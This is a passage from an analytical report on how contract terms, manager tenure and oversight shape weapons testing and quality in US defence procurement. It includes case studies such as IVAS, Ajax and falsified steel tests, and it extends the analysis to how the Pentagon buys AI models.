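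If the company doesn't test, there is still an 80% chance that someone finds any fault later. Cancellation is less likely once production has begun, so suppose a fault found at that stage leads to cancellation 5% of the time. Not testing then costs the company only $1.2 million on average, so it would rather wait, even though the government would pay for every hour of testing. It would test early only if a fault found late led to cancellation more than about 31% of the time. Contractors have some reason to expect leniency, since the JLTV went into full production despite two critical findings.

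| Contract | Average cost to the seller if it tests | Average cost if it does not test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no warranty | $11.0m | $0 | Not testing |
| Fixed price, $60m penalty | $11.0m | $14.4m | Testing |
| Cost reimbursement, 5% chance that a late fault ends the program | $7.5m | $1.2m | Not testing |
| Cost reimbursement, 40% chance that a late fault ends the program | $7.5m | $9.6m | Testing |

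A seller could also run the test and hide the result, but the False Claims Act makes this dangerous. The act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, though these are hard to prove against a company that chose to test less. The law therefore does more to deter lying about faults than to encourage companies to look for them.

### Low bids and paid changes

Sometimes neither the buyer nor the seller knows enough about the job when they sign. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, argue that this shared uncertainty matters more than what the seller is hiding. In their account, a fixed price saves money because the seller works harder, but it makes later changes slow and expensive to negotiate. If S is the saving, p the chance that the design will have to change and F the cost of renegotiating, a fixed price is better when S > pF. A fixed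 price therefore suits a simple product that the buyer can describe completely. For a complex product, cost reimbursement may be cheaper because the two sides can change the work without a dispute over the price.

Changes also give companies a reason to bid below cost. Suppose a company bids $100 million for a job it expects to cost $110 million. It also expects to make a $15 million profit on $50 million of changes that the government will order later, when no rival can bid for them. If it is right, the company beats an honest rival that bid $112 million and still makes $5 million overall.

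Testing before the award could expose such a bid, so the low bidder has little reason to test. After the award, the government pays for a repair as a contract change if its own requirement was wrong, but under a fixed price the company pays to repair its own mistakes. The company therefore has more reason to look for the government's mistakes than for its own.

A Senate hearing in March 2009 gave examples of programs that began with unrealistic promises. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition of Major Weapons Systems by the Department of Defense* (2009), the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Young, had written that several programs entered full development with "artificially low cost estimates" and immature designs. Senator John McCain said the Navy had awarded the contract for a new presidential helicopter, the VH-71, based on a proposal that the Pentagon later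 found "fundamentally unexecutable". The program's cost then doubled, adding $6 billion for 28 aircraft.

McCain also described the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship whose program at times averaged 75 change orders a week. He blamed the Pentagon for loading the ship with requirements and did not accuse the shipbuilders of planning the changes. Frequent changes make low bids profitable, but they do not prove that anyone bid low on purpose. Officials who want Congress to approve a program also have a reason to accept an optimistic price.

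Companies can afford to lose money on development because most of the profit comes from production. Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, explains that production profits are a prize for a successful design. A company's expected profit is V = D + pP, where D is its profit or loss on development, p its chance of reaching production and P its profit there. With a 40% chance of earning $100 million in production, a company could lose $30 million on development and still expect a $10 million profit. The prize encourages good designs, but it also makes companies wary of any test result that might lower their chance of reaching production.

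After awarding a contract, the government often has no other supplier to turn to. The Department of War counts five major prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, down from 51 after the Cold War. Replacing one in the middle of a program can mean paying for a second design and waiting years for it, so a threat to cancel over a bad test result is not very credible.

### What the audits show about cost

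Weapons often cost more than planned. GAO put the overruns on the Pentagon's largest programs at $295 billion in 2008. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the 2009 hearing, said the 95 programs then under way had exceeded their research budgets by 40% on average and were almost two years late. He thought the causes included too little developmental testing, but also unrealistic requirements and immature technology.

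Fixed prices have not reliably solved the problem. *Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol and Tate, 2016) measures how far unit costs rose above the estimate at the start of full development, adjusted for inflation and quantity. Its sample includes 20 programs from 1964 to 1969. Four used total-package contracts, which covered development, much of the production and some support in a single deal, and a fifth used a firm-fixed-price contract for development. Unit costs on those five rose by 131% on average, compared with 70% on the rest.

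This fits Bajari and Tadelis's warning about fixing the price of something nobody can yet describe. But five contracts are a very small sample, and they may have been for unusually difficult weapons.

David Packard, then deputy defense secretary, ended total-package contracts in 1969 and required separate decisions before development and production. Average cost growth fell from 85% to 39%. McNicol and Tate doubt that the change in contracts explains the whole fall. They also find that extreme overruns returned when the Secretary's office relaxed its oversight between 1994 and 2000. Costs rose by more than 143% on seven of the 27 programs from those years, but on only one of the 76 from the period between Packard's changes and 1994. These comparisons cover programs that began when budgets were tight. The pattern disappears for programs that began when money was plentiful.

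GAO's *Best Practices* (2008) connects contract terms more directly to quality. GAO examined 11 weapon systems and found that poor engineering, inadequate testing and defective parts had added billions of dollars to their costs. One supplier installed some fasteners incorrectly on a communications satellite, and inspectors had to recheck 1,500 fasteners on each of the first three satellites, which delayed the system by 18 months. Senior quality officials at the contractors generally agreed with GAO about the causes.

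GAO concluded that contractors had little incentive to use the best methods, because the Pentagon typically used cost-reimbursement contracts for development and paid to fix most of the problems. But GAO chose the 11 systems it studied because they had known faults, so the study can help explain how such faults arise but not how common they are.

One of GAO's own examples also suggests that the buyer can be responsible for poor reliability. The Marine Corps wanted the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an armoured vehicle that could travel from ship to shore, to meet a reliability goal set before anyone had done the detailed analysis. The contractor, General Dynamics, did the analysis and told the Pentagon that reaching the goal would take more money, but the Pentagon decided not to spend it. The vehicle later missed its goal, and the Pentagon extended development by four years at a cost of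 $750 million.

There is less evidence on profit. In 2005, GAO studied award-fee contracts, under which officials decide how much of the available fee a contractor has earned. Contractors typically received about 90% of it, even on programs that were late and over budget. This suggests that poor results cost contractors little under these contracts.

Profits on fixed-price contracts are harder to interpret because the Pentagon's guidelines have long allowed higher profits on them to compensate companies for the risk of an overrun. A high profit could reflect either that risk or cutting corners. These studies show that contractors can make money on faulty or expensive weapons, but not that they make more by testing less, because none of the studies compares what a contractor earned with how much it tested.

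### Reliability, safety and false results

Fewer studies examine whether the equipment works. In 2008, a Pentagon testing official reported that about half of the programs completing initial operational testing were not rated both effective and suitable. For some types of equipment, as many as 80% were unsuitable (DiPetto, 2008, *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*).

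The Defense Science Board (2008), which advises the Pentagon, looked for the cause. Its main finding was that programs had largely given up reliability growth, the practice of repeatedly testing a design, fixing what breaks and testing again, over the previous 15 years. Pete Adolph, a former Pentagon director of developmental testing, told a 2010 conference of the NDIA, a defence industry association, that in 1999 the Pentagon had also dismantled its office for overseeing such tests. He linked these and other changes to a sharp rise in unsuitable systems.

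Less testing during design was therefore followed by worse results, but the government shared responsibility with contractors. The Pentagon testing office, DOT&E, concluded in 2007 that programs had defined reliability poorly and ignored it in their requests for proposals and contracts. Companies had bid for the work the government described, and spending more on reliability would have raised their price without improving their chance of winning.

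The ratings are also better evidence about equipment that fails to do its job than about accidents. A truck that keeps breaking down fails a suitability test even if nobody gets hurt, although a breakdown under fire can be fatal. A reliable weapon may still have a rare and deadly fault.

Cases of falsified tests bear more directly on safety. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken bought in 2008, made steel castings for US Navy submarine hulls. According to the Justice Department, the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel over about three decades. A colleague noticed altered test cards in 2017. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but suggested that they were not fraud. It paid $10.9 million in 2020 to settle the case, and a judge sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison.

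Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to spend more on checks and maintenance to keep the submarines safe. Prosecutors also found no evidence that Bradken's managers knew of the fraud before 2017, so this isn't a clear example of a company deciding to fake tests for profit. The case does show that the 80% chance of discovery in the radar example may be far too high when the seller keeps the records and the product rarely meets the conditions the test was meant to simulate.

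The case of the aluminium maker Sapa Profiles provides clearer evidence of harm and motive. Its employees altered strength-test results for customers that included government contractors, and the Justice Department said bonuses tied partly to production had encouraged the fraud. NASA blamed the company's parts for two failed satellite launches, in 2009 and 2011, which together cost more than $700 million. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $46 million, less than 7% of that loss. A seller that expected to pay so little, and only if caught, would have little financial reason to report a failed test.

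Both frauds took place at materials suppliers, several contracts away from the government. They show that false results can reach important programs, but two convictions are weak evidence of how common such fraud is, because undetected cases are never prosecuted.

### What Congress changed in 2025

Cost records could help the government notice when a contractor has planned too little testing. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 (TINA), contractors must provide cost or pricing data for certain large contracts that they win without enough competition, and certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. The government can reduce the price if the data don't meet that standard. The law is meant to prevent overcharging, but officials can also use a breakdown of labour costs to see how many hours a contractor has set aside for testing.

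Toh and Gledhill (2025) warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the defence law Congress was then writing for fiscal year 2026 would weaken both cost disclosure and testing. Toh is a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice and Gledhill is an analyst at the Stimson Center, both research organisations. They argued that the Pentagon would know less about what it was paying for just as it began buying AI in large quantities.

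The best evidence offered for the argument about cost concerns spare parts. TransDigm, a supplier of aircraft parts, arranged for 95% of its military contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 to fall below the threshold for certified data. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the company made $20.8 million in excess profits, partly because the threshold was high. Boeing charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser, and officials had not checked the data behind its prices. These examples support the argument about cost, but they do not show that the parts were unsafe or that the companies had tested them less.

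Toh and Gledhill objected to a Senate proposal for an "alternative" pathway that would rely substantially on companies' own tests. The pathway would also blur the line between developmental and operational testing, making it harder to tell a fault that engineers can fix from a product that will never work.

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft developed for the Army. The inspector general found in 2022 that program officials had never defined the minimum level of user acceptance, and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on headsets soldiers might not want. According to Representative Robert Wittman, most soldiers in a test reported at least one physical impairment. IVAS illustrates the quality problem that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny describe, because the Army had set no minimum standard of user acceptance that Microsoft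 could fail to meet. Testing did reveal the problems, however, and the Army still had no effective prototype after seven years and $1.5 billion.

President Trump signed the law on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. It raised the threshold for certified data from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after 30 June 2026. Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that older contracts keep the old threshold. Officials must still decide whether every price is fair, and they can ask for uncertified data. Contractors with contracts above $10 million still face the same penalties for defective data.

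An exemption for "nontraditional" defence contractors may matter more. These are broadly companies that have not recently done work under the government's full cost accounting standards. PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, which summarises a Federal News Network report, says the law frees them from submitting certified cost data and from several other cost rules. It estimates that the change could affect more than 90% of the defence industrial base. That figure appears to be a share of companies, not of military spending.

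The testing provision also survived in some form. The Senate's version covered software programs, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes the final provision as an alternative test and evaluation pathway for "new warfighting capabilities". *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025) says that certain software programs can use alternative testing but have no guarantee of it, and that Congress dropped some of the more ambitious purchasing reforms. Toh and Gledhill were right about the direction of the law, but its effect on testing will depend on which programs officials admit and what evidence they accept from companies.

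Congress is still debating the new test pathway and the rules on cost data. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section that would revise the pathway. A proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CHM En Bloc 1* would remove a defence that contractors can use when they submit cost data late. Both chambers included this proposal in their bills the year before, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

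The higher threshold changes little for frontier AI. The $200 million agreements of July 2025 were far above it, but they were Other Transactions, which are exempt from the certified data requirement whatever their size. Commercial products are also exempt, and that category already includes the Army's licences for the Maven Smart System. Toh and Gledhill would narrow the definition of "commercial" and lower the threshold to $750,000. Only the narrower definition would have much effect on AI bought under ordinary contracts, and neither change would apply to Other Transactions.

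### Competition as a substitute for disclosure

Reformers reply that competition controls sellers better than paperwork does. The Department of War's strategy proposes to cut TINA requirements as competition grows, on the grounds that the market will provide "inherent cost and quality management". On this view, cost rules keep out the new companies that would challenge the five large contractors. A software firm that does not track its costs in the form the government wants may decide that the contract is not worth the trouble. If more companies can enter, officials can reject a poor product instead of studying the accounts of its only supplier.

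Toh and Gledhill doubt that the rules keep many companies out. They cite a 2022 GAO study which found that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts did not require certified data, so the requirement cannot explain most delays. They add that companies already track the costs they must report and can charge the government for the reporting. Some delays occur because contractors withhold the data or provide them late. This evidence is stronger on delay than on entry, because a study of existing contracts leaves out firms that never bid.

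Economic theory supports the reformers when the government can judge quality and buy from another supplier. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the seller protects quality because it wants the next order, and AI developers may have more future sales to lose because they have many other customers. But competition before the award can encourage low bids, and it weakens once the government depends on the winner. The strategy calls certified data "critical" for negotiations with little or no competition. It also promises companies bigger and longer deals, which may persuade them to build factories but will give the government fewer chances to switch suppliers.

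GAO's comparison with commercial companies partly supports both sides. The companies it visited had to invest their own money before they could sell anything, and their customers could buy from a rival, so they tried to find faults early. Much of this evidence came from the companies themselves, and GAO had picked them partly for their reputation for quality. Even though they could switch to a rival, customers also used financial terms to enforce quality. Siemens Medical Solutions fined suppliers of major ultrasound parts if more than 2% of deliveries failed to meet its standard. American Airlines paid Boeing part of the price when it ordered an aircraft and held back the final payment until it was satisfied that the aircraft met its requirements.

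## Do short postings lead officers to approve milestones too early?

A contractor that would rather not look for faults can skip a test only if the government lets it. The government's program manager is the official best placed to object, but is usually a military officer who will move to another job before troops get the weapon. If a short posting gives that officer a reason to accept inadequate test results, the government's daily check on the contractor fails where the contractor itself has little incentive to find faults. That would especially weaken the case for buying fast, which relies on giving program officials more authority and holding them accountable for results.

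The milestone decision authority approves milestones, and the program manager only prepares the case. When GAO surveyed program managers in 2005, about 60% of those who replied wanted more authority, particularly over money, staff and when a program was ready for its next phase. But they already had a good deal of influence over testing, with 48% reporting formal authority to set testing requirements and 49% reporting informal authority. Only 10% had formal authority over what the system had to do. A manager can therefore speed up approval by planning fewer tests or presenting weak results favorably.

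Recent reforms move the decision closer to the manager. Under the November 2025 memo that Hastings summarises, a program manager answers to a portfolio acquisition executive, who answers to the head of acquisition for that armed service, with no other office in between. The Air Force gave all its program executives the new title on 4 July 2026. The same memorandum delegated authority over milestones, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). With fewer reviewers, more depends on the evidence the manager chooses to collect.

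### Why a short posting might discourage testing

The National Research Council panel made the best-known version of the argument in 2012. A military program manager's chief task is to get the system to its next milestone, but the manager often leaves before then. The armed services generally promote the manager and appoint a successor without anyone carefully assessing the program's state. The panel concluded that such a manager has no motivation to search thoroughly for design flaws early.

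Suppose an officer with a year left in the post suspects that a vehicle's suspension will crack on rough ground. If tests confirm it, the officer has to explain a delay and ask for more money, and the successor gets the credit for a sound vehicle. If nobody runs the tests, the cracks appear a few years later, when few people will connect them with the officer.

The panel contrasted this with the car industry, where one manager typically runs a new model from planning to early sales and repairs. That manager takes the blame if the car disappoints buyers, so they have a strong reason to find faults while they are cheap to fix.

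The panel did not expect the armed forces to give up short rotations, so it proposed that the Pentagon commission an independent assessment of each of its largest programs whenever the manager changes. The reviewers would come from outside the armed services and have no part in the program's contract. They would record the program's condition at the handover, and the Pentagon would then judge the new manager only on progress from that point. Departing managers would want to find and fix faults before the reviewers arrived, and their successors would want the reviewers to record every inherited fault.

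The panel also suggested appointing either a civilian deputy who would stay for much of the development or a deputy who would take over as manager at the next milestone. It left some questions open, including how to judge a successor who inherits a poorly tested system. If the successor tests it properly, the list of known faults will grow, and a careless reviewer could conclude that the program has got worse.

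### How long managers stay

The panel reasoned from incentives and did not measure how managers with terms of different lengths behave. The data on term length are better, although the published averages differ by a factor of two.

In 2005 GAO found that managers generally stayed no more than three or four years. In 2007 it reported an average tenure of only 17.2 months for 39 programs begun since March 2001. In 2013 RAND, a research organisation, reported an average of 33.7 months. Its figure covers 370 completed terms in 136 programs between 1997 and 2011, and comes from the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on its major programs.

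RAND counted only completed terms, because counting an officer six months into a job as having stayed six months would lower the average. It estimated that 75% to 85% of managers were likely to reach two years in the job, but only about half would reach three.

The largest study, *A Study of Financial and Non-financial Incentives* (Hunter, Breen and colleagues, 2018), comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the government. It traced 705 managers of 202 major programs over 20 years, using the same annual reports. Half of the military managers who had finished their terms had stayed for less than 3.04 years, and three-quarters for less than 3.95. Civilians stayed about as long. The reports come out only once a year, so the study may have missed some very brief appointments and slightly overstated the length of others.

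These terms are shorter than the law called for. Managers of major programs were supposed to stay until the milestone nearest to their fourth anniversary in the job, which could mean six or seven years. RAND found no apparent mechanism for enforcing such rules. Officers have a strong reason to leave, since promotion normally means a new post and those repeatedly passed over may have to retire. General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said the Army rewards people for commanding organisations, not for "being associated with a program for an extended period of time."

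However, Hunter and colleagues also found that most managers who took over in the four years before a milestone were still there when it came. They counted 46 of 49 managers for Milestone B, which starts full development, and 52 of 65 for Milestone C, which allows production. The panel's description of officers leaving before the next milestone therefore fits only a minority of these cases.

An officer who stays until Milestone C can still leave before troops discover what the tests missed. Pentagon policy tried to prevent this by having a new manager arrive about six months before a milestone, win approval for the next phase and then run it. That would give the manager a reason to be careful when seeking approval. But many changes of manager were unrelated to milestones. The Navy's Standard Missile-6 program changed managers at least three times in the four years before its Milestone C.

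### What tenure has been shown to affect

None of these studies measures the quality of testing. The studies of results they cite compare tenure with cost and schedule, and their findings conflict. RAND cites a 2008 Air Force thesis on space systems that linked longer tenure to lower cost growth. Hunter and colleagues summarise a later study by Eckerd and Snider, which covered the major programs that reported to Congress between 1997 and 2010 and found no association between a manager's tenure and large cost overruns.

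Eckerd and Snider's explanation is that managers have little real influence, because so many other officials control a program's money and requirements. This is a serious objection to blaming short postings for cost overruns, but it is weaker for testing, since almost all the managers in GAO's survey said they had some authority over test requirements. Cost records can also mislead, because a fault that one manager leaves in place may raise costs only under the next manager.

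GAO concluded that managers prefer delayed testing because it keeps "bad news" at bay. Programs compete for funding every year, and a bad result can cost a program its money. This incentive has little to do with tenure. A manager who expected to stay for ten years would have the same reason to delay, and might have more to lose if Congress cut the program.

The evidence shows that postings are short and that managers have reasons to put off tests, but it doesn't show that short postings cause the delay. Short postings could still make the delay worse, as an example with invented figures shows.

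### A hidden fault and a delivery bonus

Suppose a weapon has a hidden fault with a 15% chance of surfacing in each year of use. The officer in charge suspects it and could run a test that would certainly find it. The test would delay delivery, which the officer expects would weaken their record at the next promotion board and cost them $30,000 in future pay. If the fault surfaces while the officer is still in charge, the blame will cost them $100,000 in the same way. If it surfaces afterwards, the successor gets the blame.

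The chance that the fault surfaces within n years is 1 − 0.85ⁿ. An officer with one year left therefore faces a 15% chance of blame, and one with four years left faces a 48% chance. Skipping the test costs the first officer $15,000 on average, which is less than the $30,000 cost of running it, so that officer skips it. Skipping it would cost the second officer about $47,800, so in this example the longer posting leads the officer to run the test, as supporters of longer postings hope.

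A $25,000 bonus for delivering on time would remove the reason to test for the officer with four years left. The officer would collect it only by skipping the test, so the average cost of skipping would fall to $22,800. Any bonus above about $17,800 would have the same effect. Such a sum is realistic, since the heads of Pentagon components could already approve cash awards of $10,000 to $25,000 for civilian staff when Hunter and colleagues wrote.

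The timing of the bonus matters as much as its size. Suppose the Pentagon pays the $25,000 at the end of the four years, and only if no serious fault has appeared. An officer who skips the test then has a 52% chance of receiving the bonus, which makes it worth about $13,000 on average. Under this arrangement, skipping the test costs $34,750 on average, so testing is again the better choice.

The panel's handover assessment can work even for an officer with one year left. If the reviewers have a 50% chance of finding a fault that has not already surfaced, the officer's chance of blame rises from 15% to 57.5%.

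| Officer's situation | Average cost of skipping the test | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year left | $15,000 | $30,000 | Skipping |
| Four years left | $47,800 | $30,000 | Testing |
| Four years left, $25,000 bonus on delivery | $22,800 | $30,000 | Skipping |
| Four years left, $25,000 bonus after four years without a serious fault | $34,750 | $30,000 | Testing |
| One year left, handover assessment with a 50% chance of finding the fault | $57,500 | $30,000 | Testing |

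With these figures, about an 18% chance of the reviewers finding the fault would be enough to change the officer's decision. A handover assessment could therefore do more than keeping the officer in post for three extra years, as long as the reviewers are independent and the Pentagon acts on what they find.

The officer in the example is surer of the fault than most would be. An officer who thought the fault only 50% likely would skip the test even with four years left and no bonus. The example also assumes that officers care only about their careers. In an Army survey of 253 people in key acquisition posts, cited by Hunter and colleagues, 83% said a desire to make a difference motivated them, and 24% named higher pay. Many officers would run the test because soldiers might otherwise get hurt. But an officer who is unsure about the fault can sincerely believe that soldiers are better off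 getting the weapon on time.

### Four-year terms with pay for delivery

The 2025 reform lengthens postings and rewards speed. According to Hastings, the memo sets a minimum posting of four years for program managers and portfolio executives, and ties their incentive pay to delivery time, competition and "mission outcomes". It also calls for a way to remove poor performers immediately.

The four-year minimum is a smaller change than it seems, since the old law already called for about four years and most managers left sooner. The Department of War admits in its strategy that it has often failed to follow its own tenure policies. It promises to study how longer terms affect military careers, but unless promotion boards start to reward officers for staying, managers may keep leaving early.

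If the terms do hold, the effect on testing will depend on how the Pentagon weighs the three grounds for incentive pay. Officials know on delivery whether a system is on time, but they may need years to learn whether it works in the field, so a bonus paid soon after delivery will mostly reward speed. If a missed date counts as poor performance, an officer who delays a system for testing also risks removal.

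The plan to reward risks that "result in successful outcomes" has the same weakness. If the Pentagon judged success a year after delivery, 85% of the officers who delivered a weapon with the example's hidden fault would look like successful risk-takers.

Hunter and colleagues warned of this in 2018, when Congress was asking about bonuses for managers who delivered on time and on budget. Borrowing a comparison from labour economics, they thought program managers were much more like commercial bankers than hedge fund managers. A hedge fund soon sees its managers' returns, so it can pay them by results. A commercial bank may not know for years whether a loan was sound, so it typically pays a salary and relies on experience and qualifications. A program manager paid for meeting dates might accept much higher repair costs in later years to avoid missing a milestone.

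Delivery incentives can also be badly designed in simpler ways. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes fees of hundreds of millions of dollars meant to speed up deliveries of the F-35 fighter. The contractor could deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

### Deciding by date or on evidence

A program can enter its next phase because it has passed a set of tests or because the planned date has arrived. The National Research Council panel wanted decisions based on tests, with meaningful pass-or-fail criteria for each phase. It wanted systems kept out of operational testing until earlier results strongly suggested that they would pass. The Pentagon already had rules like these, and the panel thought many of the department's problems came from failing to enforce them.

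The 2025 memo tells portfolio executives to organise programs around the schedule as far as practicable, with fixed delivery cycles. This need not mean less testing, since a company that releases a product every year can leave out a feature that fails its tests and include it the next time. GAO recommends a similar approach, and reports that leading companies review the case for each product at least every six months and save their largest investments until they have validated a design. A fixed date becomes dangerous when officials also refuse to drop features, because then they can meet the date only by cutting testing.

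Pentagon programs have often moved ahead without the evidence they were supposed to have. In 2005 GAO found that only 42% of programs had a stable design by their design review. GAO's July 2026 assessment found that 18 of the 40 programs that joined the Pentagon's fast-track pathway between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they joined. GAO also found that some of the costliest programs had postponed intermediate steps during the past year without changing their final delivery dates. If those dates hold, the programs will have less time to fix any problems found in the remaining tests.

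Budgets add to the pressure to approve milestones early. GAO says the Pentagon has an incentive to sign large development contracts and commit money quickly to avoid losing it to another program. Officials often measure success by the money spent, and a program that pauses for more tests looks as if it doesn't need its budget.

The Navy's Constellation-class frigate shows how expensive early commitment can be. The Navy took up contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for six ships before it had completed the basic and functional design. In November 2025 it announced that it was ending work on four of them.

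Starting production before testing ends can still make sense in an emergency, or when stopping a factory would cost more than repairing the first few units. The risk grows with the number of units the government buys before it knows whether they work.

### IVAS and Ajax

The Army took that risk with IVAS, Microsoft's augmented-reality headset. The program produced nearly 10,000 headsets in its first two versions, but they did not meet soldiers' needs. Program officials told GAO that the headsets would go into storage, though the Army might use some for tests.

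Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* reports that soldiers had heavily criticised the first version, but the program did not put the next version, 1.1, through operational testing. GAO contrasted this with its usual advice to test a complete system in realistic conditions before spending heavily on production. The Army bought thousands of headsets despite the results of earlier user tests.

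The Army has since moved to a successor program and chosen the defence technology company Anduril to develop a prototype. Anduril plans to test continuously with soldiers and use their feedback to improve later versions. Soldiers had complained of neck pain, and Task & Purpose (2026) reports that the company's own EagleEye headset moves the battery to a chest plate to take weight off the head. If a few soldiers had worn prototypes for a day, they could have suggested the same change before the Army ordered thousands of headsets.

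In Britain's Ajax program, production ran ahead of testing and crews were injured. The British Army ordered 589 vehicles in the Ajax armoured family from General Dynamics. A safety notice in December 2018 restricted their use because of vibration and said they would eventually need a design change. Trials continued, but the Ministry of Defence halted them in November 2020 and again in June 2021 over noise and vibration. It later identified about 310 people who might have been exposed to them, some of whom needed continuing treatment for their hearing. By the end of 2021, the ministry had paid about £3.2 billion and received 26 vehicles.

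In early November 2025, the government declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, meaning that the first unit was ready to deploy. Later that month, about 30 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration after an exercise, and the ministry paused use of the vehicle.

Neither case shows that a short posting caused the mistake. But in both, people inside the program knew of serious problems while the government was still paying for production. A longer posting would have helped only if it had given someone with authority a reason to act on what soldiers were already reporting.

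### What replaces milestones for AI

Most agreements with AI developers never reach a Milestone C, but officials still have to decide whether a model is good enough to buy, connect to a network and update. These decisions are spread among several people, and no single decision requires all the evidence that a milestone would.

The decision with the most money at stake is whether a prototype has succeeded. Section 4022(f) of Title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon follow a prototype agreement with a production award, without a new competition, if it chose the company for the prototype competitively and the company completed the project successfully. Pentagon guidance has allowed officials to call a project successful if it meets its key technical goals, satisfies the measures in the agreement or produces an unexpectedly good result that justifies production.

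In 2025 the Department of War made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement. The department says that in March 2025, a few months before the awards, it made Other Transactions the default for buying software through its software pathway. For many AI purchases, the closest thing to a milestone will therefore be the finding that a prototype succeeded.

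The value of a success finding as a safety check depends on what the prototype agreement counts as success. Suppose the agreement requires only that 10,000 analysts use a model every week and rate it as helpful. A model that occasionally invents an intelligence source could pass easily, because analysts rate the answers before anyone discovers the mistake. If the agreement also requires the model to stay below a set error rate in a government test, officials must base the finding partly on evidence of how often the model errs. The officials who negotiate the agreement therefore settle much of the later decision before seeing any results.

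Military managers typically stay in a post for three years. An officer who takes over at the start of a two-year prototype will therefore be there for only one year after the production award, and can leave with a successful prototype on record but little experience of how the model performs in wide use.

A model also needs security authorisation, in which a senior official accepts the risk of running it on a particular network. The reviewers look mainly at whether outsiders could break in, whether data could leak and who has access. These checks are essential for classified work, but a secure model can still give a commander bad advice. The authorising official is likely to be blamed more for a security breach than for a late delivery, so their incentives differ from the program manager's. That may make the official more careful, though only about the risks that the authorisation covers.

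Someone has to decide whether to accept each new version of a model. Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release means that the deadline largely determines this decision. As Hastings describes, the November 2025 memo would also let portfolio executives modify systems within set limits without complete recertification. Engineers can set such limits for a truck's alternator by specifying its size, voltage and output. Setting them for a model is much harder, because retraining it to write better code may also change how it answers questions about targets.

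### One posting, many versions

The argument against short postings is weaker for common faults in AI models. Many people use a popular model every day, so a common fault may surface within weeks, while the officer who accepted the model is still in charge. A fault with a 15% chance of surfacing each month has a 48% chance of surfacing within four months, the same as the weapon's fault had over four years. If a developer replaces its model every four months, an officer who stays for four years will oversee 12 versions, and even an officer on a one-year posting would see the results of several decisions and could learn from them.

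Replacing a bad version of a model is also much easier than rebuilding a vehicle. If the developer still offers the previous version, the officer can return to it within days, so accepting an update too early does less lasting damage. For office work, where people can usually correct a mistake, this supports Hegseth's preference for speed. It offers little support if a fault first appears when a model helps to choose a target, because returning to the previous version would not undo the harm.

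Frequent updates make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a rare fault. A fault with a 15% chance of surfacing each year has only about a 5% chance of surfacing in the four months that a version is in use. The officer might stay for another three years, but by then the version will have been replaced. If the developer happens to remove the fault in the next update, nobody will learn that the officer accepted a dangerous model. If the fault remains in later versions, the chance that it surfaces over the four years is again 48%, but several officials may have approved models that contained it by the time it does.

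Longer postings therefore help less when buying AI than when buying weapons, because a version of a model may be replaced before its faults appear. The panel's handover assessment would still be useful if reviewers could trace decisions to particular versions. They would need to know who accepted each version, which tests it had passed and which problems users had reported. They would also need access to old versions to find out when a fault began and whether a test at the time would have caught it. A developer can withdraw an old version at any time unless the contract says otherwise, so the government has to secure that access before it accepts the first model.

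## Can testing offices and auditors correct these incentives?

A company that gains by leaving faults undiscovered may behave differently if someone independent is likely to look for them, and so may a program manager who would rather hear about them later. This can work even if the overseer doesn't catch every fault. In the earlier radar example, testing paid only if a fault had at least a 61% chance of coming to light. Suppose users would discover it half the time. If an outside office caught 22% of the faults that users missed, the total chance of discovery would reach 61%. Testing would then become the cheaper choice, provided the company paid the same $60 million penalty for faults the office caught.

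This works only if the company believes the office might examine its program and the office is free to report what it finds.

### A tester outside the chain of command

Congress created the Pentagon testing office in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the vote followed scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. The armed services test the weapons they want to buy, so Congress placed a director above them who reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

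The office's main power is to approve or reject test plans. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, it approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual test plans, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It rejected one of each because the programs had not set aside enough resources to check that their simulations were accurate. Many approvals came with conditions, such as testing every intended capability or including arctic and tropical environments.

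The office cannot stop a program on its own, as the JLTV showed. A critical finding matters only if someone with more power acts on it. The Secretary can overrule a service, and Congress can withhold money.

### What overseers gain and lose

Testers have a reason to ask for too much testing. They may have to explain to an inquiry why they cleared a dangerous vehicle, but they lose very little by asking for an unnecessary month of trials, because the program pays for the trials and it is the troops who wait longer for the vehicle. Hegseth's complaint about "testing for the sake of testing" is therefore plausible.

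The office rejected only two of 117 documents. That doesn't settle how much influence the office has, because program managers may add tests to a plan in advance when they expect the office to insist on them.

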